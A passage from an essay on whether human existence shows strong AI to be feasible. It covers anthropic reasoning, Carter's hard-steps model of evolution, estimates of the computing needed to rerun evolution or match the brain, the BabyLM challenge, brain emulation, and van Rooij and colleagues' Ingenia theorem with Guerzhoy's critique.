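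The physicist Brandon Carter made the same point in 1983 about the origin of life. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) writes his argument in the form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(easy | life) = P(life | easy) P(easy) / [P(life | easy) P(easy) + P(life | hard) P(hard)]

Here "life" means that there is life on Earth, and "easy" and "hard" are the two hypotheses about how readily life begins. Carter holds that we were bound to find life on our own planet under either hypothesis, so P(life | easy) and P(life | hard) both equal 1. Since P(easy) and P(hard) add up to 1, the right-hand side reduces to P(easy), which means that observing life on Earth doesn't change the probability that life begins easily.

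*The Abiogenesis Timescale* objects that this treatment runs into the problem of old evidence. A fact we already know has probability 1 under every hypothesis, so by this standard no known fact could support a theory, yet scientists constantly test theories against known facts. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) agrees with the objection, arguing that before life began, nothing distinguished Earth from any other lifeless planet of its kind, so what happened here is informative about all of them.

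The objection is right that known facts can count as evidence, but it doesn't remove the bias. Someone who interviews only lottery winners learns nothing about the odds from hearing that each of them won, even though each winning ticket was an ordinary ticket before the draw. Similarly, nobody chose Earth for study before life appeared on it.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

How much we should infer from our own existence depends on how we should reason about being one observer among many. Shulman and Bostrom consider the two leading approaches.

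Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from their reference class, which is the set of observers they count themselves among, such as human beings or all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. To apply it, you multiply the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it whose situation you could not tell apart from your own, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

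Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms; if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling, heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred would be after tails, so seeing the number raises the probability of heads to 100/101. With self-indication, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the room number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

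Suppose that the universe contains 10¹² suitable planets and that two hypotheses start out equally probable. On the first, intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in 100, which gives about 10¹⁰ inhabited planets. On the second, it evolves on one in 10¹⁰, which gives about 100. Intelligent beings are almost certain to exist somewhere on either hypothesis, since even on the second the chance that no planet has any is only about e⁻¹⁰⁰. All of them will find that they evolved, so the self-sampling assumption leaves the two hypotheses almost equally probable. The self-indication assumption favours the first by 10¹⁰ to 100, or 10⁸ to 1, if each inhabited planet has about the same number of observers like us. Someone who initially thought the second hypothesis a million times more probable than the first would end up thinking the first a hundred times more probable.

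The figure of 10¹² planets is invented but reasonable. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* cites estimates that imply about 10⁵ planets in our galaxy with an atmosphere like Earth's, so 10¹² would take ten million galaxies, and the observable universe has far more than that. The number of planets also matters under self-sampling. If the chance per planet were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a universe with 10¹² planets would almost certainly contain no observers, so our existence would be overwhelming evidence against that hypothesis. The selection effect can hide difficulty that extreme only if the universe is vastly larger, which it may be, since some cosmological theories make it infinite.

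Self-indication would rescue the evolutionary argument almost by itself, but many people distrust it for that reason, because it yields strong conclusions about the world from hardly any observation. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence made the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ scenario a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival, someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the scenario is false. Self-indication also requires anyone who gives some probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it.

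We see no aliens, and if intelligence were very common, another civilisation might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. Given this, self-indication favours explanations in which civilisations like ours are common but never spread, perhaps because travel between stars is impractical or because they destroy themselves. Even so, it still gives a negligible probability to intelligence being extraordinarily hard to evolve.

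Neither assumption is generally accepted. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) was inspired by a paper on the subject by Radford Neal of Toronto but disagrees with it. Meanwhile, it makes sense to ask what someone who accepts only self-sampling can learn from the history of life.

### Intelligence in distant lineages

Self-sampling hides the difficulty only of developments that observers need. Humans could have evolved without echolocation, which bats use to find insects in the dark. Suppose echolocation exists either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth then multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis against the first by 100. Similarly, observers need intelligence to have evolved once in their own ancestry, but not in other lineages. If it also evolved independently in other lineages, which biologists call convergent evolution, that is evidence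 that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, and the selection effect cannot explain it away.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles did, and they remember, signal to one another visually and use tools. Moravec's *Robots That Rove* mentions small octopuses that learn to open a container of food. Corvids, such as crows and ravens, last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and appear to recognise themselves in mirrors.

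These animals count against the idea that learning, memory and tool use are extraordinarily hard to evolve once there are nervous systems. They are weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, because an octopus brain may work in a way that natural selection could never extend to mathematics. Their wormlike ancestor may also have had some rare feature that made all the later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that were already present in a common ancestor. Nervous systems themselves evolved only once, on Shulman and Bostrom's account, so they might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve.

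In a set of slides on the subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that the animal evidence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor. The jump from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to a human may be the hard part. Or the ancestor's type of brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and we find it in our past only because observers could not have arisen without it.

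No other species on Earth has reached the human level, but that doesn't necessarily mean the jump is difficult, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and driven many species to extinction. If the first species usually blocks the rest, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even if their kind of intelligence evolves easily.

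### The hard-steps model

The dates of events in the history of life offer further evidence. Carter noted that evolution took about as long to produce humans as the Sun will last, to within a factor of about two. He saw no reason why these two timescales should be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took much longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would typically do so not long before their star died. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime allows, and that our planet was lucky.

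His model attributes the delay to a small number of hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter defines a hard step as one that is essential to the evolution of intelligent observers but against the odds in the time available. The steps must happen in order. Once its predecessors are complete, each step has the same small chance of happening in any given year. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected date of step number m out of n, on the few planets that complete them all:

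t_m = m × t_h / (n + 1)

Here t_h is how long the planet can support complex life. In the formula, the steps are evenly spaced on average, with the same gap between the last step and the end of that period. A very unlikely step is about equally likely to happen at any time, so on planets where all n steps happen in time, their dates behave like n random numbers between 0 and t_h arranged in order.

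The difficulty of each step doesn't appear in the formula. The economist Robin Hanson explained why with a lock-picking example. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most people fail, and we hear only about those who succeed. In a typical success, the two easiest locks take about as long as expected, while each of the other three takes between a quarter and a third of an hour. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about the same time in a successful attempt. We can therefore use the dates of hard steps to estimate how many there were, but not how hard they were.

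The estimated number of hard steps depends on how long Earth will remain habitable. Carter used ten billion years, the Sun's expected lifetime. Humans appeared after about four and a half billion, close to the middle, which fits a single hard step. Later studies of Earth's climate suggest that the planet will be habitable for a total of only five or six billion years. On that estimate, humans arrived more than three-quarters of the way through, and three to six steps fit best. Much larger numbers fit badly. Among planets that complete n steps while habitable, the fraction that finish by time t is (t / t_h)ⁿ, where t_h is how long the planets stay habitable. Hanson calculated that with seven steps and 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21% would have finished as early as Earth did.

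Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck cannot have sped up our evolution evenly over billions of years, because that would have required hundreds or thousands of hard steps. They also conclude that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the timing of evolution would not reveal one kind of luck. Suppose that the first nervous system to evolve arrives quickly and takes over every available niche, and that only one planet in a billion gets a type that can be extended to human-level intelligence. The dates on those lucky planets would look ordinary.

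They concluded overall that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while the self-sampling assumption gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support.

### Recent work on the hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They worked with the five most popular candidates from earlier writers: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that Carter's model predicts this even spacing.

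Their alternative is that changes in Earth's environment determined when humans could evolve. If the early planet could not support animals, for instance, animals could not evolve until the environment changed, which takes geological ages. On this view, humans evolved late because the planet became suitable for them late, and they may have evolved fairly quickly once it did.

They also argue that an event can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The chloroplasts of plants arose more than a billion years ago, when a complex cell captured a simpler, photosynthetic bacterium. Biologists long thought such a capture had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*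 are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today could tell that the event had happened twice. The first lineage to make an innovation may also keep others from repeating it by taking up the resources they would need.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any particular transition might have been delayed until the environment allowed it, but he thinks their account leaves too much unexplained. He asks why the major transitions should be so evenly spaced, and why the typical gap should roughly match the time Earth has left, which he considers a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps. A theory on which intelligence arises readily must also explain why the universe looks empty. Hanson thinks it would need a huge improbability of another kind, such as a stage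 at which life nearly always settles permanently into the wrong one of many possible states, or a barrier still ahead of us.

Watson takes a middle position by adding environmental delays to Carter's model. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and a billion years or more separated the first eukaryotes from the changes that made large animals possible. If Δ is the total time during which the next step could not yet happen, the expected date of the last step becomes

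t_n = (n × t_h + Δ) / (n + 1)

Suppose that humans appeared four-fifths of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years. The best fit is four steps without delays, or about 2.7 with delays of 1.5 billion years. Watson counts the arrival of humans as one step and suggests oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and eukaryotes as the others.

Astronomers may be able to test these views. If there are no hard steps, most living planets that stay habitable long enough should develop oxygen-rich atmospheres. If Watson is right, astronomers will almost certainly find no such atmospheres. Oxygen together with methane would be strong evidence of a thriving biosphere, but oxygen alone would not be conclusive because it can build up without life.

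For AI, where the hard steps occurred matters much more than how many there were. Engineers do not need to reproduce photosynthesis or cells to build a computer, but a hard step in the evolution of the human brain would be a more serious problem. Watson believes there was one, because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues are less sure. They cite a comparative review that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals, and they suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives before one species eliminated the rest. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) identifies the genetic code and symbolic language as the difficult steps. If language was the hard part, engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can give a machine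 language that people have already written down.

A step that was hard for evolution can be much easier for someone who can inspect the result. A participant in *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* suggested that evolution had hit on an extraordinarily unlikely combination that people would never find by searching. Another asked why people couldn't reverse-engineer it from the brain. A third compared searching to looking for a needle in a haystack, and reverse engineering to copying a machine that already finds needles. The luck that evolution needed is a serious obstacle mainly for engineers who search without studying the brain.

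### The cost of rerunning evolution

The most literal way to use evolution as a guide is to repeat it on a computer. Genetic algorithms already copy its method on a small scale. In principle, a large enough genetic algorithm could produce human-level intelligence without anyone understanding how that intelligence works. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing this would take.

Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, and assume that most of the computation would go to simulating brains to see how well they perform. Most of the neurons belong to insects. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, the total is 10²⁴. The estimate is deliberately high, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons. The human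 population before agriculture had fewer than 10¹⁸ in total.

The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. It is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), which are roughly steps of arithmetic per second. A very simple model of one neuron running at natural speed needs about 1,000 FLOPS, and an electrically realistic one needs about 1.2 million. More detailed models could need up to 10,000 times more than the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons together might need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. To simulate a billion years in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than nature.

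Shulman and Bostrom put the total between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their assumptions, but they do not explain the lower one, and even the model they list that needs the least computation gives about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and the first to pass 10¹⁸ did so in 2022. If computers improved tenfold every 6.7 years, as they assumed, a century of progress from 10¹⁶ would reach only about the bottom of their range.

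The range may be far too high, because engineers could avoid most of the waste in natural selection. For example, they could test each candidate on short, well-chosen problems instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and that they have no good way to tell. But the range also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, and a physically exact world would take far too much computation to be practical. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to operate in real time, and important stages of evolution might take them millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that savings could reduce the computation enough for this form of the argument to succeed.

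The estimate also assumes that one run would be enough. If intelligence arises on only one suitable planet in 10¹⁰, as in the less favourable hypothesis above, engineers who copied evolution faithfully would need about 10¹⁰ runs to expect one success. Completing them all within one year would raise the requirement to between 10⁴¹ and 10⁵⁴ FLOPS.

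## What the brain shows about the cost of running and learning a mind

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb, although the evolutionary search that produced it was enormously long and wasteful. This proves that 20 watts can be enough to run a mind. Human beings are much weaker evidence about how much work it takes to produce a brain from scratch, because every person begins life with one that evolution has already shaped.

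Machine learning has the same difference between using a program and training it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises objects in pictures. It needs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify one image, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

### How much computing a brain is worth

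Carlsmith wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He assumed that a powerful enough computer could perform any cognitive task the brain performs, and asked how powerful it would have to be. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the answer.

The estimate he takes most seriously starts from the brain's mechanisms. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to its synapses, where each spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each arrival, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS.

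He also considered scaling up from a part of the brain whose work a program can already imitate. He gives this less weight, because nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing and because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He takes estimates from the visual cortex as evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't far too low, although estimates based on some neural-network models of the retina are higher.

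Physics gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each of a computer's operations corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, matching the brain takes at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPS. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

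He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required below 10%. Neither figure is an estimate of the minimum computing needed, because the most efficient way of doing a task may not resemble the brain's. Any argument from an existing system has this limit, since a working example can only show that some amount of computing is sufficient.

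Carlsmith calls his numbers "back-of-the-envelope calculations", and he gives good reasons for caution. Besides spikes, neurons signal with gases and small proteins that spread through the surrounding tissue, and with direct electrical connections. Other brain cells, called glia, may also take part. If these matter to thinking, imitating a brain would take more computation than imitating its spikes alone. Neuroscientists also can't yet record from all the synapses of a single neuron in a living brain, so they can't check which simplified models of neurons are accurate.

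Better instruments might not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a chip from early home computers, where they could observe and alter anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not produce a useful account of how the chip processes information. Carlsmith found that experts often disagree about the burden of proof. Some start with a simple model of the neuron and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start with the full biological detail and ask for evidence that anything can be left out. He suspects the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower estimates.

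If Carlsmith's central figure is right, computers are already fast enough to run a mind. When he wrote, the Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second on up to 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power consumption. But a mind also needs memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Storing even one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take more than a thousand H100s. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

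### Thirty years of learning

A person's upbringing and education also take computation. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ operations by age thirty. At 20 watts, it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in that time, about half the electricity an average American household uses in a year.

Developers of the largest AI models already use far more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 language model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is among the largest published estimates for any model. The comparison with a human life depends on which of Carlsmith's figures one uses.

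| Rate assumed for the brain (FLOPS) | Operations in 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | one two-thousandth as much |

The difference in energy is larger still. H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would use roughly 240 million kilowatt-hours to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 46,000 times what a brain uses in thirty years.

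A brain learns within that budget, so at least one way of learning fits within it. This gives some support to the view that engineers have all the computing they need and are using it badly. But matching the amount of computing in a human life was not sufficient with the methods of 2022. Google's PaLM, a language model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than a brain performs in a lifetime on the central estimate, and few people thought it was generally intelligent.

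Part of the explanation is that a child is born with much already in place. A language model begins training with billions of numbers set at random, whereas a newborn has working eyes, a cortex divided into areas, reflexes, an interest in faces and voices, and neurons that change with experience in ways that tend to be useful. Evolution produced all this through a search that would take at least 3 × 10³⁸ operations to repeat, on Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions. An estimate that counts only thirty years of a person's life leaves out that search.

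It is hard to say how much evolution built into the brain. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte, and most of it has nothing specifically to do with the brain. It is too small to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, so the inherited part must consist largely of rules for growing a brain and for learning. Those rules are compact, but they can still be extremely hard to find.

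The comparison also understates what training a model produces. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, in dozens of languages and on subjects as varied as law, chemistry and cricket, whereas a thirty-year-old knows only what one person can learn in thirty years. Developers can also copy a trained model as often as they like, while each person has to learn to read separately.

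### The words a child hears

Large models also use huge amounts of text. Estimates of how much speech children hear vary, but a common range is two to seven million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of thirteen. Meta trained its 2023 model Llama 2 on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 1.5 trillion words. A child who heard seven million words a year would need more than 200,000 years to hear that many.

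The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how well models can learn from about as much language as a child receives. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants may use fewer than 100 million words in the "Strict" track and fewer than 10 million in the "Strict-Small" track. The training text includes speech addressed to children, transcribed conversation and children's books. The organisers want to make training cheaper and to make models more useful for studying how children learn language.

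*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first competition, reports that the winners beat Llama 2 on the organisers' tests, although Llama 2 was trained on about 15,000 times as much text as the Strict track allows. In many of the tests, a model must choose between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. So a program with no built-in knowledge of grammar can learn a good deal of it from roughly as much language as a child hears.

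This doesn't close the gap, because a thirteen-year-old can follow an argument, invent an excuse and explain the rules of a new game, and the BabyLM models can do little of that. Some of the best early entries also made up for having less text partly by using more computing, going through the same text hundreds of times, which no child does. In 2024 the organisers found that scores rose with the amount of computing used in training, and in 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

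Children also get information that a text-only model lacks. They see what people are talking about, they can ask questions, and adults respond to what they say. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. But children born blind also learn to talk without hearing trillions of words, so sight can't be the main reason people can learn language from so little of it. An inherited head start is a better candidate. Children prove that a learner can learn language from 100 million words, but possibly only if it has such a head start.

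### Copying a brain instead of finding one

Whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain on which Chalmers's argument relies, would avoid the search for a mind because the emulation would inherit everything that evolution and a lifetime of learning had put in that brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on whole brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. Their technical survey does not address whether an emulation would be conscious or would preserve anyone's personality.

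Even a small nervous system is hard to simulate. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020, Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to build one, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

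Mapping has since advanced quickly. In October 2024 a large consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the emulation report, and his colleagues used this map to build a simple model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar and those that make it extend its mouthparts to feed. In April 2025 another consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, together with recordings of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

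In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions announced that they had simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The team built the wiring from data on many animals, so the simulation is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex and is not an emulation in the sense used here.

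As of 2026 nobody has emulated the brain of a mammal, mainly because researchers lack the necessary measurements rather than the computing power, at least if Carlsmith's estimates are roughly right. Researchers make wiring maps by cutting dead tissue into very thin slices and imaging them with electron microscopes. The images show where the synapses are and how large they are, but not exactly how strongly each one acts, how it changes with experience, or which chemical signals reached it when the animal was alive. Recordings from living brains could supply some of this information, but they cover only a small fraction of the neurons at a time.

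The argument from human existence gives the most support to the kind of machine that engineers are furthest from being able to make. Almost all the companies that say they are close to strong AI are trying to create a mind by training, and the argument gives less support to that approach.

### A proof that the search is hopeless

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved mathematically that such a search cannot succeed in practice. They have no quarrel with the idea that thinking is a form of computation, and they grant it throughout. Their complaint is that people move from "possible in principle" to "possible in practice", and they quote Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. In terms of the argument from human existence, they accept premise 3 on its weak reading and reject it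 on the strong one.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person showed in it. Situations are strings of n ones and zeros, so n measures how complicated they are, and behaviours are strings of some other fixed length. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a probability distribution D, which describes what people do in which situations. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset that a human might show in situation s.

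Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit K. The program describes an algorithm A, and with probability at least δ(n) that algorithm must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the chance that A behaves as a human might in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the chance that a random guess would be human-like. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A must do better than that by ε(n). The margin ε(n) and the probability δ(n) can both be small and may shrink as situations grow more complicated, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

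These terms are generous. Dr. Ingenia's data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable algorithm, possibly a fast one, is guaranteed to exist. She does not have to succeed every time, and her algorithm only has to be slightly better than guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that if her problem is too hard, the messier problem real engineers face must be harder still.

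Here, a problem is "too hard", or intractable, if it can be solved in principle but every method takes time or memory that outgrows any practical supply. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. As n goes from 10 to 100, n² rises from 100 to 10,000, while 2ⁿ rises from about a thousand to about 10³⁰.

The proof rests on a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 about a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gives you a way of drawing examples, each of which pairs a string x of n bits with a one-bit answer y. You also get a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

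- Some efficient program of length at most k always gives the right answer.
- No program of length at most k gives the right answer with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(nᵃ), where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The task is to tell which of the two cases holds. In the second, the advantage over coin-tossing is only 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, when a = 1/2 and n = 10,000. Hirahara showed that telling the cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. A fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find, such as scheduling school classes. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it, so calling the problem intractable relies on that belief.

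Van Rooij and colleagues then show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. For any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, she can give the method the examples, with the strings x as situations, the answers y as behaviours, and K equal to k. The method produces an algorithm, and she tests it on fresh examples to count how often it is right. She repeats the whole procedure a reasonable number of times and keeps the best algorithm.

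If a perfect program exists, each attempt with her method has a fair chance of finding a program noticeably better than a coin toss, so at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed. If no good program exists, nothing the method finds can be noticeably better than a coin toss. She can therefore use the best score to tell quickly which case is true. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so no such learning method can exist. They call this the Ingenia Theorem.

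They conclude from it that any AI engineers produce in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that systems that seem human are "decoys" that careful testing will expose. They extend this to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that modeling the mind one piece at a time would not help, because if people could make all the pieces and fit them together quickly, they would have a quick solution to the whole problem.

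### What human existence does to the theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that an algorithm for human behaviour exists and allow that it may run quickly, but they deny that anyone can find it quickly from examples. Similarly, a password can be short and quick to type but still hard to guess. The obvious objection, that the problem can't be impossible because human beings exist, therefore partly misses their claim.

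A better version of the rejoinder, that evolution did find the algorithm, is about a different problem from Dr. Ingenia's. Dr. Ingenia has to match human behaviour that already exists. Evolution had no behaviour to match, because human behaviour is whatever the creatures that evolved happened to do, and any other behaviour would have counted as success too.

This defends the theorem but makes it less relevant to strong AI. If natural selection could produce general intelligence without having human behaviour as a target, engineers might too, and the theorem does not cover that search. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" cognition as if the result applied equally to both, but in their formal problem they score an algorithm only on whether it does what humans might do. A machine could solve every problem people can solve and still fail that test if it solved them in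 ways no person would.

Children are a harder case for the theorem, because they learn from examples of human behaviour and within a few years acquire the language and manners of whatever community they grow up in. One could fairly reply that a child can do this because its human brain already gives it most of what it needs, but Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including one that starts with the same advantages. If thinking is computation, as the paper grants, then at least one method can learn real human behaviour in a reasonable time. So the theorem can't be true of human behaviour in particular, and its conclusion must depend on something else.

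Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues describe D as the distribution of human behaviour when they set out the problem, but in the proof they let D be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. The reduction needs this freedom because it feeds Dr. Ingenia's method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that they themselves say has no special connection to human cognition. A method that worked only on human behaviour could not be used this way, so the contradiction would not arise.

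Guerzhoy's simplest argument is that the proof would also rule out learning tasks that programs can already learn. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so one could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that no program can feasibly learn to label them. But programs learned to do this well in 2012. The same reasoning would make it infeasible to learn to tell whether a picture is on average darker or lighter than mid-grey, which is a trivial task.

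Guerzhoy argues that the proof establishes only that no method can quickly learn every pattern a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. Cryptographers depend on it when they design functions whose outputs are easy to compute but practically impossible to predict from examples. Human behaviour is more predictable than the output of such a function. Someone choosing a chess move follows the rules of chess, and someone speaking English mostly produces English. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to declaring a particular logic puzzle infeasible because puzzles of its type are hard in the worst case, even though that puzzle may have a structure that makes it easy.

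His objection also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower limit on the real difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data and a low pass mark. But they also required her method to work on every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, which no real engineer needs. Unless somebody shows that this requirement doesn't make the task harder, the easier conditions prove nothing about the difficulty of real AI.

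Van Rooij has suggested on social media that the restriction to distributions a computer can sample efficiently is significant. Guerzhoy replies that it isn't nearly strict enough, because it allows distributions under which people usually utter strings of symbols that no speaker of any language would produce.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

A defender of the theorem might object that people can follow almost any algorithm given the rules, such as encrypting messages by hand, so human behaviour must include some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that the pattern may become easy to learn if the examples include the intermediate steps. If the examples leave out both the steps and the secret key, nobody could learn to predict the results, but that is no more interesting than failing to guess a stranger's password. He adds that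 somebody has already written computer code for most of the complicated algorithms people actually carry out, and a learning program could read that code.

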